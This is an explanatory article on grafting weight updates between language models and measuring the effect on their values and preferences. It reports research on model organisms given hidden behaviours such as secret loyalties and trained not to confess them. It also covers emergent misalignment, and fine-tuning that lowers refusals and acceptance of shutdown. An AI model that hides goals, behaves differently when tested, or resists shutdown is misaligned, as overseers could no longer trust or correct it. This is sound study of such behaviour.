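# Knowledge grafting into large language models and its effect on their values

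## What knowledge grafting is

Knowledge grafting means editing the numbers inside a language model to give it something that another model has already learned. Engineers take a component from one model (a set of changes to its numbers, a few layers, or a compressed record of what it learned in training) and build it into another. Most of them want to add a capability, such as mathematics or a new language. But the numbers that produce a model's mathematics also produce its refusals and moral judgements, so a graft meant to improve its mathematics may also disturb those refusals and judgements.

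### Weights and the stages of training

A large language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text. It calculates each prediction from the text so far by multiplying and adding with its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them. The weights are arranged in matrices, which are grouped into layers that run one after another. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the predictions closer to a set of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one stage of training. Two checkpoints of the same model share an architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and matrices, and differ only in the numbers.

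Developers first train a model on a vast amount of general text. The resulting base model continues documents fluently but does not yet act as an assistant. Some developers then continue training on chosen documents, a step called mid-training. Post-training comes last. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual course. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of good responses to a set of instructions, and preference optimization then uses pairs of responses to push the model towards the one people chose and away from the one they rejected. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. The final checkpoint is the post-trained model, which the public talks to. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing checkpoint further on a narrower set of examples.

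Synthetic document fine-tuning, which matters a good deal for grafts of beliefs and values, trains a model on generated documents that describe a world in which a chosen claim is true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where, for example, cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then drafts and revises them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model on them by next-word prediction.

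Subtracting a model's weights before any kind of training from its weights afterward gives a weight update, also called a task vector in the research literature. A full update is as large as the model, but an adapter is a smaller version. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), stores the update to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can store a full-size update to it as a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 131,000 numbers.

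The donor is the model that supplies the transplanted component, and the host is the model that receives it. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) use both words this way in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. "Graft" can mean either the component or the resulting model.

### The basic operation

The simplest graft is a sum:

new weights = host weights + serving strength × update

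The serving strength is a single number that sets how much of the update to apply. The following example uses invented figures for a model with only three weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| Base model after training on new documents | 0.60 | −1.20 | 0.50 |
| Update (the difference) | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Host: the post-trained model | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.90 |
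| Graft at serving strength 1 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.60 |
| Graft at serving strength 2 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.30 |

At strength 1, the third weight becomes 0.90 + 1 × (−0.30) = 0.60. At strength 0.5 it would be 0.75, and at strength −1 it would be 1.20, which moves the host away from whatever the update encodes.

The same row can also be calculated from the base model. Post-training changed the base weights by −0.10, +0.20 and +0.10, so adding the document update to the base weights and then adding those three changes again gives 0.50, −1.00 and 0.60. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) relies on this identity to add beliefs learned on a base model to its post-trained version. The graft approximates a model trained on the documents in mid-training and then post-trained. The match is not exact because post-training that started from the altered weights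 would have changed them somewhat differently. Grafting is usually compared with direct training, which fine-tunes the post-trained model itself on the same documents.

The arithmetic doesn't guarantee a working model, because no training run ever used 0.60 for the third weight together with the other two values. Experiments show that such sums often do work, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) reviews the standard explanation. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained checkpoint tend to stay in the same region of low loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so points between them have low loss too. For an even average of two trained models, the loss exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their weights, where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. A shared starting point keeps that distance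 small. However, this bound only covers error on a particular set of examples, and a model can keep its error low on algebra while answering a moral question differently.

### What can move from donor to host

The table shows the mildest case, in which an update is moved from one checkpoint of a model to another. Both checkpoints come from the same base, so the third weight has much the same function in each.

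Copying whole layers is cruder than the sum, because it replaces the host's weights instead of adding to them. If the third weight were a layer, copying it from the document-trained model would replace the host's 0.90 with 0.50 and erase everything post-training had done to that weight. The sum gave 0.60 and kept the effect of post-training. Lee and colleagues copied an unbroken run of layers, between 15% and 35% of the total, from models trained for reasoning into instruction-tuned hosts of the same architecture, with no training afterwards. *Beyond Learning* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) instead copies single matrices whose name and shape match in the two models, choosing those whose activity differs most on the target task, and calls this "model transplantation". Both teams tried to improve performance in mathematics, and neither measured values.

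An update fitted to one model is of little direct use to a model with unrelated weights, even if every matrix has the same size, because the order of units inside a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the units and their connections to match leaves the network's computation unchanged. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Weight 3 in one independently trained model therefore has no particular relation to weight 3 in another. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of the two models' weight matrices and projects the adapter from one set onto the other, without any training data. *GRAFT* (2026) describes two older methods. LoRA-X restricts the adapter during training so that it will project cleanly later, and Trans-LoRA uses synthetic examples to train a new adapter on the new model to reproduce what the old one did. *GRAFT*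 itself uses an ordinary adapter as the starting point for more training. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) adds up the updates that different models learned for the same task and applies the same sum to all of them, without translation.

Another way to transfer knowledge is distillation, which trains one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. No weights are copied, so the two models can have different architectures, and the student's training determines where in the student the knowledge ends up. In *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models via Modular SkillPacks*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) turn this into a graft by subtracting the student's old weights from its new ones and compressing the difference into a detachable package.

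Merging is closely related to grafting. It combines the weights of two or more models into one, most simply by averaging them, so that weights of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.50. Song and Zheng count adding task vectors as merging, and the distinction between merging and grafting is indeed loose. The two can usefully be distinguished by purpose, since merging blends models on an equal footing, while grafting adds a new part to a host model that should otherwise stay the same.

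### From task arithmetic to grafts of values

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task vector and showed that people could add, subtract and combine these vectors. Adding the vectors for two image-recognition tasks to one model gave, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialist models, and adding the vectors for all eight tasks gave 91.2%. The team also combined vectors by analogy. To judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp examples, they took a vector for judging Amazon reviews and added the difference between the vectors for unlabelled Yelp text and unlabelled Amazon text.

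Their subtraction experiment came closest to testing values. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments until a classifier marked 57% of its outputs as toxic. Then they subtracted that update from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model's error on ordinary text hardly rose. Fine-tuning on civil comments instead lowered toxic outputs only to 1.8%, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that an update can carry a style of speech. However, the classifier scored wording, and the experiment didn't test how the edited model would decide between competing considerations.

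The phrase "model grafting", in the sense used here, comes from *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023), which studied how little of a fine-tuned model must be copied into the pre-trained model to recover the skill. The method learns a mask that assigns a one or a zero to each weight. The grafted model uses the fine-tuned value where the mask is one and the pre-trained value where it is zero. In RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights (about 0.01% of the total) recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Choosing the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse. The grafted models' confidence was also better calibrated than that of the fully fine-tuned models.

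That result held for models trained with plain gradient descent. For models trained with AdamW, the optimizer most language-model developers use, it held only when the researchers added a penalty on how far the weights could move. The tasks were ones like sentiment and paraphrase detection, and did not involve values.

Much of the later work tries to keep multiple updates from interfering with one another. TIES-Merging and DARE thin out each update before adding it, and the MergeKit toolkit made such methods accessible to hobbyists. In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) breaks task vectors into their main directions to reduce interference, routes each input to the directions that suit it, and reduces the computation needed to search for good combinations by a factor of up to fifty. The thesis also suggests that the arithmetic works because a task vector approximates the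 gradient, the direction in which training would first move the weights. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) addresses the same question with formal proofs. Other researchers moved updates from base models to their chat versions. Nutter and colleagues say their closest forerunner is a 2024 method that taught a base model a new language and added the update to the chat model.

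Nearly all of this research measured capabilities. Research on transplanting values is recent. For instance, *Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) applies task vectors to rankings of values, such as honesty before justice.

### What counts as value behaviour

Value behaviour means what a model chooses, endorses, refuses or does when considerations conflict. The term describes outputs, whether or not the model wants anything.

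Agarwal and Choudhury give an example of a conflict between values. A teenager learns that a younger sibling, who is struggling at school, has been lying about homework. Telling the parents would serve honesty but keeping the secret would serve another value, and neither choice is correct until someone says which value ranks higher. Models also show what they endorse through their opinions. Bhatia and colleagues ask models questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and class the answers as support, neutral or oppose. A question about the current immigration rate would not count, since it asks only for a fact. Refusals also express values, because turning down a request puts another consideration above the user's wishes. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied about 308,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models and inferred values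 from what the model endorsed, how it redirected requests and what it resisted. They found strong resistance in 3.0% of the conversations.

A model can prefer an outcome without working any better to get it, so its choices and its actions need separate treatment. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes and found consistent rankings. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a winning entry would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance, while text written after a simple instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. A graft that changes a model's stated preferences may therefore have no effect on its work.

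### Three ways a graft can affect values

The first possibility is intended transfer, in which someone isolates a value in the donor and transfers it to the host. To succeed, the transfer must change the decisions it was meant to change and leave the rest as they were.

Ordinary fine-tuning readily produces accidental change, a shift in values that nobody intended. Bhatia and colleagues trained one Llama base model on two popular instruction datasets, neither designed to teach views on immigration. The dataset drawn from real chats raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. The other barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. Grafting an update from such a run into a host model may transfer the shift as well.

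A successful edit can also have unintended effects. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, edited a tiny classifier that had always kept promises so that it would favour helping more people. The edited classifier earned a perfect score by choosing the larger group in every conflict. Ji then rescored the same answers against a policy under which a promise should still win if breaking it would help only one or two more people. The edited classifier had kept none of those promises. Although the classifier is far simpler than a language model, the same problem applies to testing language models, because a test made up only of cases that should change cannot reveal what else changed.

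The remaining effect is loss of consistency, which Nutter and colleagues treat as separate from a shift in what a model prefers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a host picks option A over option B 90 times out of 100. If it picks A only 10 times after one graft, its preference has reversed but is as firm as before. If it picks A 55 times after a different graft, it still leans toward A but has hardly any preference left. A test that measures only how often the model picks A would show a drop in both cases, and both would be counted as a change of values. Narrow fine-tuning is known to cause this kind of inconsistency. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked again. Neither longer reasoning in the training data nor a change of tone fully fixed the problem, but mixing in innocuous data restored consistency in the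 politically slanted economics models where the researchers tried it.

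## How a model's values are measured before and after a graft

A graft's effect on values is the difference between the values measured in the host and those measured in the grafted model. Nutter and colleagues measure preferences with a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which infers a model's ranking of outcomes from many choices between two options.

### From choices to utilities

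Mazeika and colleagues start with a list of 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They show the language model two outcomes, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they ask each question ten times, swap the order of the options, and pool the answers to get a probability that the model chooses one outcome over the other.

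Swapping the order of the options matters because models often favor a letter when the options are close. When the choice was between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when the sum was lowered to $1,000. Pooling the two orders turns the constant "A" into a 50–50 preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as expressing indifference, and they found that pooling made many models' other choices easier to predict. Their finding doesn't rule out a habit of answering "A" that overrides weak preferences. A graft that strengthened this habit would be hard to distinguish from one that made the model indifferent.

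Raw choices don't yet give a ranking. Some contradict each other, and 500 items form 124,750 pairs, which is a lot of questions. Researchers therefore fit a Thurstonian utility model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It describes the value of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean, μ, and a spread, σ. A choice between two outcomes then works like drawing one number from each curve and picking the outcome with the higher number. The probability of choosing x over y is

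P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two means are equal, P is 0.5. If both spreads are 1, a gap of 1 between the means gives a probability of 0.76, and a gap of 2 gives 0.92. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best explain the observed choices, and the formula then supplies a probability for every pair, including pairs nobody asked about.

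Mazeika and colleagues ask a model to compare only some pairs of outcomes. They start with random pairs, fit utilities to the answers, and then ask mainly about pairs whose mean utilities are close and whose outcomes have been compared few times. They check the fit on held-out choices. The fit was better in larger models, and contradictions such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x fell below 1% in the largest.

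A good fit shows that a model's choices are orderly, but not that the preferences behind them guide anything else it does. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time. But Zhou and Ackerman fitted 28 utility rankings that each predicted over 85% of held-out choices, and these rankings made no difference to how well the models wrote.

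### Decisiveness and direction

Nutter and colleagues use a fixed list of 500 items and collect 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the number of possible pairs. They do not sample answers repeatedly. They read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer. They also set σ to 1 for every item, so less consistent choices bring the values of μ closer together. From the fitted probabilities they calculate μ-decisiveness:

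μ-decisiveness = the mean of |2P − 1| over all pairs

If P is the probability that a model picks a given item from a pair, |2P − 1| is 0 when both items are equally likely to be chosen and 1 when the choice is certain. The unmodified Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.653 on average, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.848. These averages correspond to choosing the preferred item about 83% and 92% of the time. Because ordinary models differ this much, a grafted model's score is hard to interpret without its host's score.

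Suppose a host chooses the first item in three pairs with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The values of |2P − 1| are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and their mean is 0.33. If a graft weakens these preferences to 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5, the mean falls to 0.10. But if a graft reverses them to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the values are again 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the mean is still 0.33. The score therefore detects a loss of consistency but not a change of direction.

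The second statistic that Nutter and colleagues calculate has the same blind spot. They take 1,000 sets of three items that are neighbors in the ranking and work out how likely the model is to contradict itself by going round in a circle. Let p be the probability of choosing the first item over the second, q the second over the third, and r the third over the first. The chance of a circle is then

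pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

Three coin tosses give 0.25. Reversing every preference merely swaps the two products, so the total stays the same.

Correlating the utilities before and after the graft would reveal a reversal. Mazeika and colleagues use this correlation to compare different models and to compare one model's answers under different wordings. The table gives the correlation for an invented host with four items, when σ is 1.

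| | μ of item A | μ of item B | μ of item C | μ of item D | μ-decisiveness | Correlation with host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Graft that blurs everything | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Graft that reverses everything | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| Graft that swaps A and B | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

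A study of grafts needs both measures, because each detects what the other misses. The correlation also needs a reference point, because two fits to the same unchanged model won't agree perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues had a model simulate American politicians, and their results give a rough scale. The simulated utilities of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13.

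In the last row of the table, swapping two items lowers the correlation noticeably because there are only four. With 500 items, a graft could reverse every preference about one topic and still leave the overall correlation close to 1. Detecting such a local change requires targeted tests, such as forced-choice moral dilemmas or a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. Beliefs need separate tests because a graft can cause reality drift, in which the model loses the ability to tell real things from invented ones.

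The error bars on μ-decisiveness are narrower than the true uncertainty. Nutter and colleagues obtain them by redrawing the items 1,000 times and refitting the utilities. This shows how much the score depends on the choice of items, but not how much it would vary if the training were repeated. It also does not correct for a preference for one answer letter.

### Damaged preferences in fine-tuned models

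Nutter and colleagues took their list of items and their concern about consistency from Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a flaw or quirk so they can study it. The note is about whether such training damages the model in other ways.

The team tested three collections of models. The Open Character Training adapters give a model a personality, such as poetic or loving. The AuditBench adapters give a model hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalties. They were trained on synthetic documents to instill the behavior, then trained not to confess it. The models in the third collection show emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples produces broadly harmful behavior.

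Almost every model organism had a significantly lower μ-decisiveness than the model it came from. Emergent-misalignment models of every size showed this drop, though it was smaller when the original model was already indecisive. When Nutter and colleagues trained four AuditBench behaviors directly into the post-trained Qwen3-14B, its score fell from 0.653 to an average of 0.334.

Most organisms kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but did considerably worse on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about features such as length and format. They also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. One AuditBench model, trained to defer to users, produced well-formed reasoning 100% of the time before training and 56% of the time afterwards. Among 18,584 completions from the Qwen organisms trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional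 AI system or laboratory from those documents. The team examined 300 of these mentions and judged 41% to be unrelated to the prompt.

Readers of the note disputed much of this. One commenter accepted that μ-decisiveness "maybe points at something real" but called the remaining evidence quite weak. The commenter argued that error on web text is a poor measure for a model trained as an assistant, that the losses on MMLU were very small, and that a model trained to be poetic or humorous should be expected to follow exact instructions less well. The commenter was surprised, however, that a small Llama model trained for "goodness" became worse at following instructions. A developer of AuditBench explained that the Qwen organisms were trained on a chat format without any reasoning, which probably broke their reasoning, and that AuditBench's main results came from Llama models.

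These objections are mostly persuasive, but they do not refute the findings that decisiveness fell and training data leaked. Independent researchers replied that they had found similar leaks in many public model organisms outside AuditBench. For grafts, the fall in decisiveness matters most. If a grafted model makes a different moral choice from its host, the graft may have transferred a value, or it may have weakened the host's preferences until the choice was close to random.

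### How far values move in ordinary training

Bhatia and colleagues measured how ordinary post-training changes a model's values, which gives a baseline for judging whether a change after a graft is large or small. They did not test any grafts. They measured the model's stances with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. On a sample of 100 answers, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

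The team calculates two quantities from the averages. Drift magnitude is the change in the probability of a stance between two checkpoints. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest value. The Llama model that became more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a dataset of real chats, had a drift time of only 9%. It picked up the stance of its examples, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral. In Alpaca, the synthetic dataset that made the same model more supportive, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive.

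Preference optimization usually moved stances less. The team compared three algorithms. PPO trains a separate model to score responses and penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. DPO uses no scoring model but still measures progress relative to the starting point. SimPO makes no comparison with the starting point and stops widening the gap between responses once the preferred one is ahead by a set margin. The table gives the reported changes in stance on immigration.

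| Training | Change in probability of a stance |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat | Neutral +0.38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca | Support +0.15 |
| PPO on a standard preference dataset | Support +0.11 |
| DPO on the same dataset | Neutral −0.12 |
| SimPO on the same dataset | Support +0.18 |
| PPO on pairs chosen to favor support | Support 0.00 |
| DPO on pairs chosen to favor support | Support +0.53 |
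| SimPO on pairs chosen to favor support | Support +0.15 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from standard preference data as minimal, which is a little strong given that SimPO raised support by 0.27 on climate change. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually differ more in style than in stance. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO then moved the model further than supervised fine-tuning had. When the team reversed the labels to favor opposition, the reported change was 0.46, but opposition still did not become the dominant stance.

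By this standard, a graft that moved a stance by 0.05 would have had less effect than a routine round of preference training, while one that moved it by 0.40 would have had as much effect as supervised fine-tuning. Unlike μ-decisiveness, the measure shows a stance's direction but can miss how firm it is. It averages over answers and questions, so a model that firmly supports half the proposals on a topic and firmly opposes the rest can get the same result as one that answers at random.

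### Separating the content of a graft from the act of grafting

Any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, whatever the examples contain. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, designed a test that separates this general effect from the effect of the examples' content. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests, and drift is a change in it. The experiments used fine-tuned models, but the same design applies to grafts.

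Kaplan tested three dispositions. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model declines resources or power beyond what its task needs. Another thirty tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The last 35 were harmful requests, which tested whether it refuses when it should. A separate language model classified the replies.

Kaplan had every model answer every question twice to find out how much the results vary by chance. On the questions about resources and power, the difference between the two sets of answers was statistically significant for 2 of 40 models, about what chance would produce. Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. For Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before answering, this was about 3 percentage points on resources and power. It was 11 points or more on harmful requests, where there were fewer questions,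 so the test could miss a considerable change in refusals.

Kaplan then produced drift on purpose by fine-tuning on 6,000 medical questions with answers that were correct, subtly harmful, or a mixture of both. Every version used the same questions and the same amount of training. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired kind of answer with its reasoning switched on.

| | Unmodified | Trained on correct advice | Trained on harmful advice |
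|---|---|---|---|
| Declines extra resources or power | 95.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% |
| Accepts being stopped or modified | 91.4% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Refuses harmful requests | 87.1% | 78.6% | 62.3% |

Training on harmful advice lowered refusals by 24.8 points compared with the unmodified model. Training on correct advice lowered them by 8.5 points, so the harmful content accounts for only about 16. The 8.5-point drop is within the margin of error, but it is credible because training on correct advice also lowered refusals by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 in Qwen with its reasoning switched off. Measurements of the model's internal activity were even less specific to the harmful content. Correct advice shifted Qwen's internal measure of power-seeking, and the harmful content added a further shift about half as large. However, the answers of the model trained on correct advice did not become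 more power-seeking.

A study of grafts needs the same kind of control. Researchers would train a second update on an equal amount of harmless text, starting from the same checkpoint and with the same settings, and add it to the same host at the same serving strength. Any difference between the two grafted models would then come from the content of the documents. Any difference between the harmless graft and the host would be an accidental effect of grafting itself. In some experiments, Nutter and colleagues build this control into the update by subtracting a model trained on ordinary text from one trained on their documents. For their main comparisons, they instead test a grafted model against its untouched host and against a model trained directly on the same documents. Those comparisons show which method does less damage, but not how much of the damage comes from the content.

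A single overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, harmful training lowered Kaplan's combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the score for declining resources and power by about 18.

Switching off the model's reasoning made an even bigger difference. When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen scored only 1.2 points lower on resources and power than the version trained on correct advice, too small a gap to detect. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. In a further experiment, allowing about 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning reduced the gap from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was rarely misaligned, so the model was not planning harm and then hiding it. Kaplan thinks the most likely explanations are that training on answers without reasoning mainly changed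 how the model answers directly, and that reasoning lets its earlier safety training take effect again.

These results come from two small models, and most doses had only one training run. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, so the method could miss drift in a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Within the set on resources and power, however, the most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others.

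When the host model can reason, researchers should test the graft with reasoning both on and off. The preference test that Nutter and colleagues use takes the model's answer from the next token, so the model can't reason before answering. A fall in μ-decisiveness on this test may therefore be larger than any change users would notice with reasoning on.

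## Adding an update learned on the base model to its post-trained version

Training a post-trained model directly on synthetic documents can roughly halve its μ-decisiveness, as it did in Qwen3-14B. Nutter and colleagues avoid much of this drop by training the base model on the documents instead, then adding the resulting update to the post-trained model.

### The algorithm and its alternatives

The procedure needs a set of synthetic documents and two checkpoints of one model, before and after post-training. It has two steps:

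1. Train an adapter on the documents by next-word prediction, with the base model's own weights held fixed.
2. Add the resulting update to the post-trained weights, normally at serving strength 1.

Let B stand for the base weights, P for the post-trained weights and Δ for the update. Then

graft = P + Δ = B + Δ + (P − B)

This is the general form of the sum in the three-weight example. Training P directly on the documents also produces a sum, P + Δ′, where Δ′ is the update learned by starting from P instead of B. The two updates differ because each training step depends on the weights it starts from.

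Real mid-training gives B + Δ + R, where R is the change that post-training makes when it starts from B + Δ. The graft replaces R with P − B, the change that post-training made when it started from B. The graft's error is therefore R − (P − B), and calculating it requires the post-training run that the graft is meant to avoid.

| Method | Model that learns the documents | Post-training | Cost of trying new documents |
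|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | Base | Reuses the existing change | One fine-tuning run |
| Direct training | Post-trained | Comes before the documents | One fine-tuning run |
| Real mid-training | Base | Runs again after the documents | Fine-tuning plus full post-training |

If the training data mixes synthetic documents with ordinary web text, Δ also includes whatever the model learned from the web text. Nutter and colleagues remove this with an "anchored graft", which replaces B in the subtraction with the control model trained on ordinary text. In one experiment on Qwen3-14B that updated all the weights, the anchored graft solved 64.5% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 56.2% for the plain graft. Its μ-decisiveness was also higher, at 0.143 compared with 0.095. Some of the plain graft's damage therefore came from the extra training on ordinary text, not from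 the synthetic documents.

### When the effects of two updates add up

Two weight updates can always be added together, but their effects don't necessarily add. Suppose a toy model has two weights, w1 and w2, and outputs w1 × w2. Both weights start at 1, so the output is 1. Training on documents raises w1 by 1, and post-training raises w2 by 1. Either change alone gives an output of 2. If the effects added, both changes together would give 3, but 2 × 2 is 4. The extra 1 comes from an interaction between the changes, which a graft doesn't account for because each update was trained without the other.

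If mid-training had come first, post-training could have adjusted to the weights it changed. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, w1 and w2, and post-training aims to raise that output by 1. Starting from weights of 2 and 1, post-training only needs to raise w2 to 1.5 to get an output of 3. The graft reuses the change that post-training made to the original base model, which raises w2 to 2 and the output to 4.

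For changes of any size, a and b, the output is

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

The interaction is ab. When both changes are 1, it is half as large as their separate effects combined. When both are 0.1, it is only a twentieth as large. The same reasoning applies to any smooth function, which is nearly a straight line over a short enough distance. A first-order Taylor expansion expresses this for a network f with input x, starting weights θ₀ and update τ:

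f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each weight. Where the approximation holds, effects add.

Small changes are only part of the explanation. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. Adding the updates for eight tasks to one version of CLIP gave an average accuracy of 71.4%. Adding the same updates to the straight-line approximation of the network gave only 57.1%, so the real network's accuracy depended partly on effects that the approximation leaves out.

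Researchers argue that addition works because of "weight disentanglement", meaning that each update changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. To measure departures from this, they take inputs from one task and measure how often the model's prediction changes when they add the other task's update. They do the same for the second task and sum the two rates. In CLIP, this error was small near the pre-trained weights and grew when both updates were multiplied by more than 1. Randomly initialized networks don't have the property, so it must arise in pre-training. Fine-tuning can also encourage it, and *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a training penalty to do so.

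Grafts of beliefs can't fully meet this condition. Post-training changes a model's response to almost every prompt, including prompts about the documents' topic, so the two updates affect overlapping inputs. The graft has to rely on a weaker form of separation, such as the documents changing what an answer claims while post-training changes how the model presents it.

### Earlier grafts from base to post-trained models

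Researchers have used this sum since 2023, mostly to improve capabilities. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) continued training the base version of Meta's Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then added the "chat vector", which is the chat model's weights (P) minus the base model's (B). If C is the weights of the model trained on Chinese, C + (P − B) equals P + (C − B), so this is the same as adding the Chinese update to the chat model.

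GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 80 questions in Chinese on a scale from 0 to 10. The graft scored 7.03. A Chinese model fine-tuned on about 80,000 examples of instructions and answers, without the chat vector, scored 6.13. A model with both the fine-tuning and the chat vector scored 7.37. The chat model, trained on the Chinese text and then on the same examples, scored 6.46.

The chat vector also carried over refusals, which makes this an early case of intended value transfer. The fine-tuned Chinese model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of prompts about insults and 37.5% of prompts about crime, compared with 13.5% and 8.0% for the grafted model. On prompts about physical harm, however, the grafted model gave unsafe answers more often, at 5.5% compared with 1.5%.

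The two updates interacted in a way that made the model reply in the wrong language. When Huang and colleagues added the chat vector to another Chinese model, only 20.9% of its replies to safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but the share of unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. The vector evidently made the model more likely both to answer in English and to refuse, and halving it weakened both effects. After the model was fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, adding half the vector produced replies entirely in Chinese, and 1.5% of answers about insults were unsafe.

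The same post-training change can also work on a newer base model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues added the post-training update from Llama 3.0 8B to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose by 46.9% and surpassed that of Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1.

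Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, used grafting to solve a different problem. Fine-tuning a post-trained model often made it worse, so they fine-tuned the base model on 2,000 varied instruction examples and added the update to the post-trained model. They justified this by pointing out that the two checkpoints have very similar weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the differences add up to only about 3% of the weights' total size. This is weaker support than it seems, because that 3% contains everything that distinguishes an assistant from a model that only continues documents.

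When Wu and colleagues began fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, the post-trained model's error on the examples was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and its gradient was 3.25 times as large. Its gradient fell sharply early in the run, but its error was still 2.4% higher at the end. The researchers interpret this as resistance from the model's earlier instruction training.

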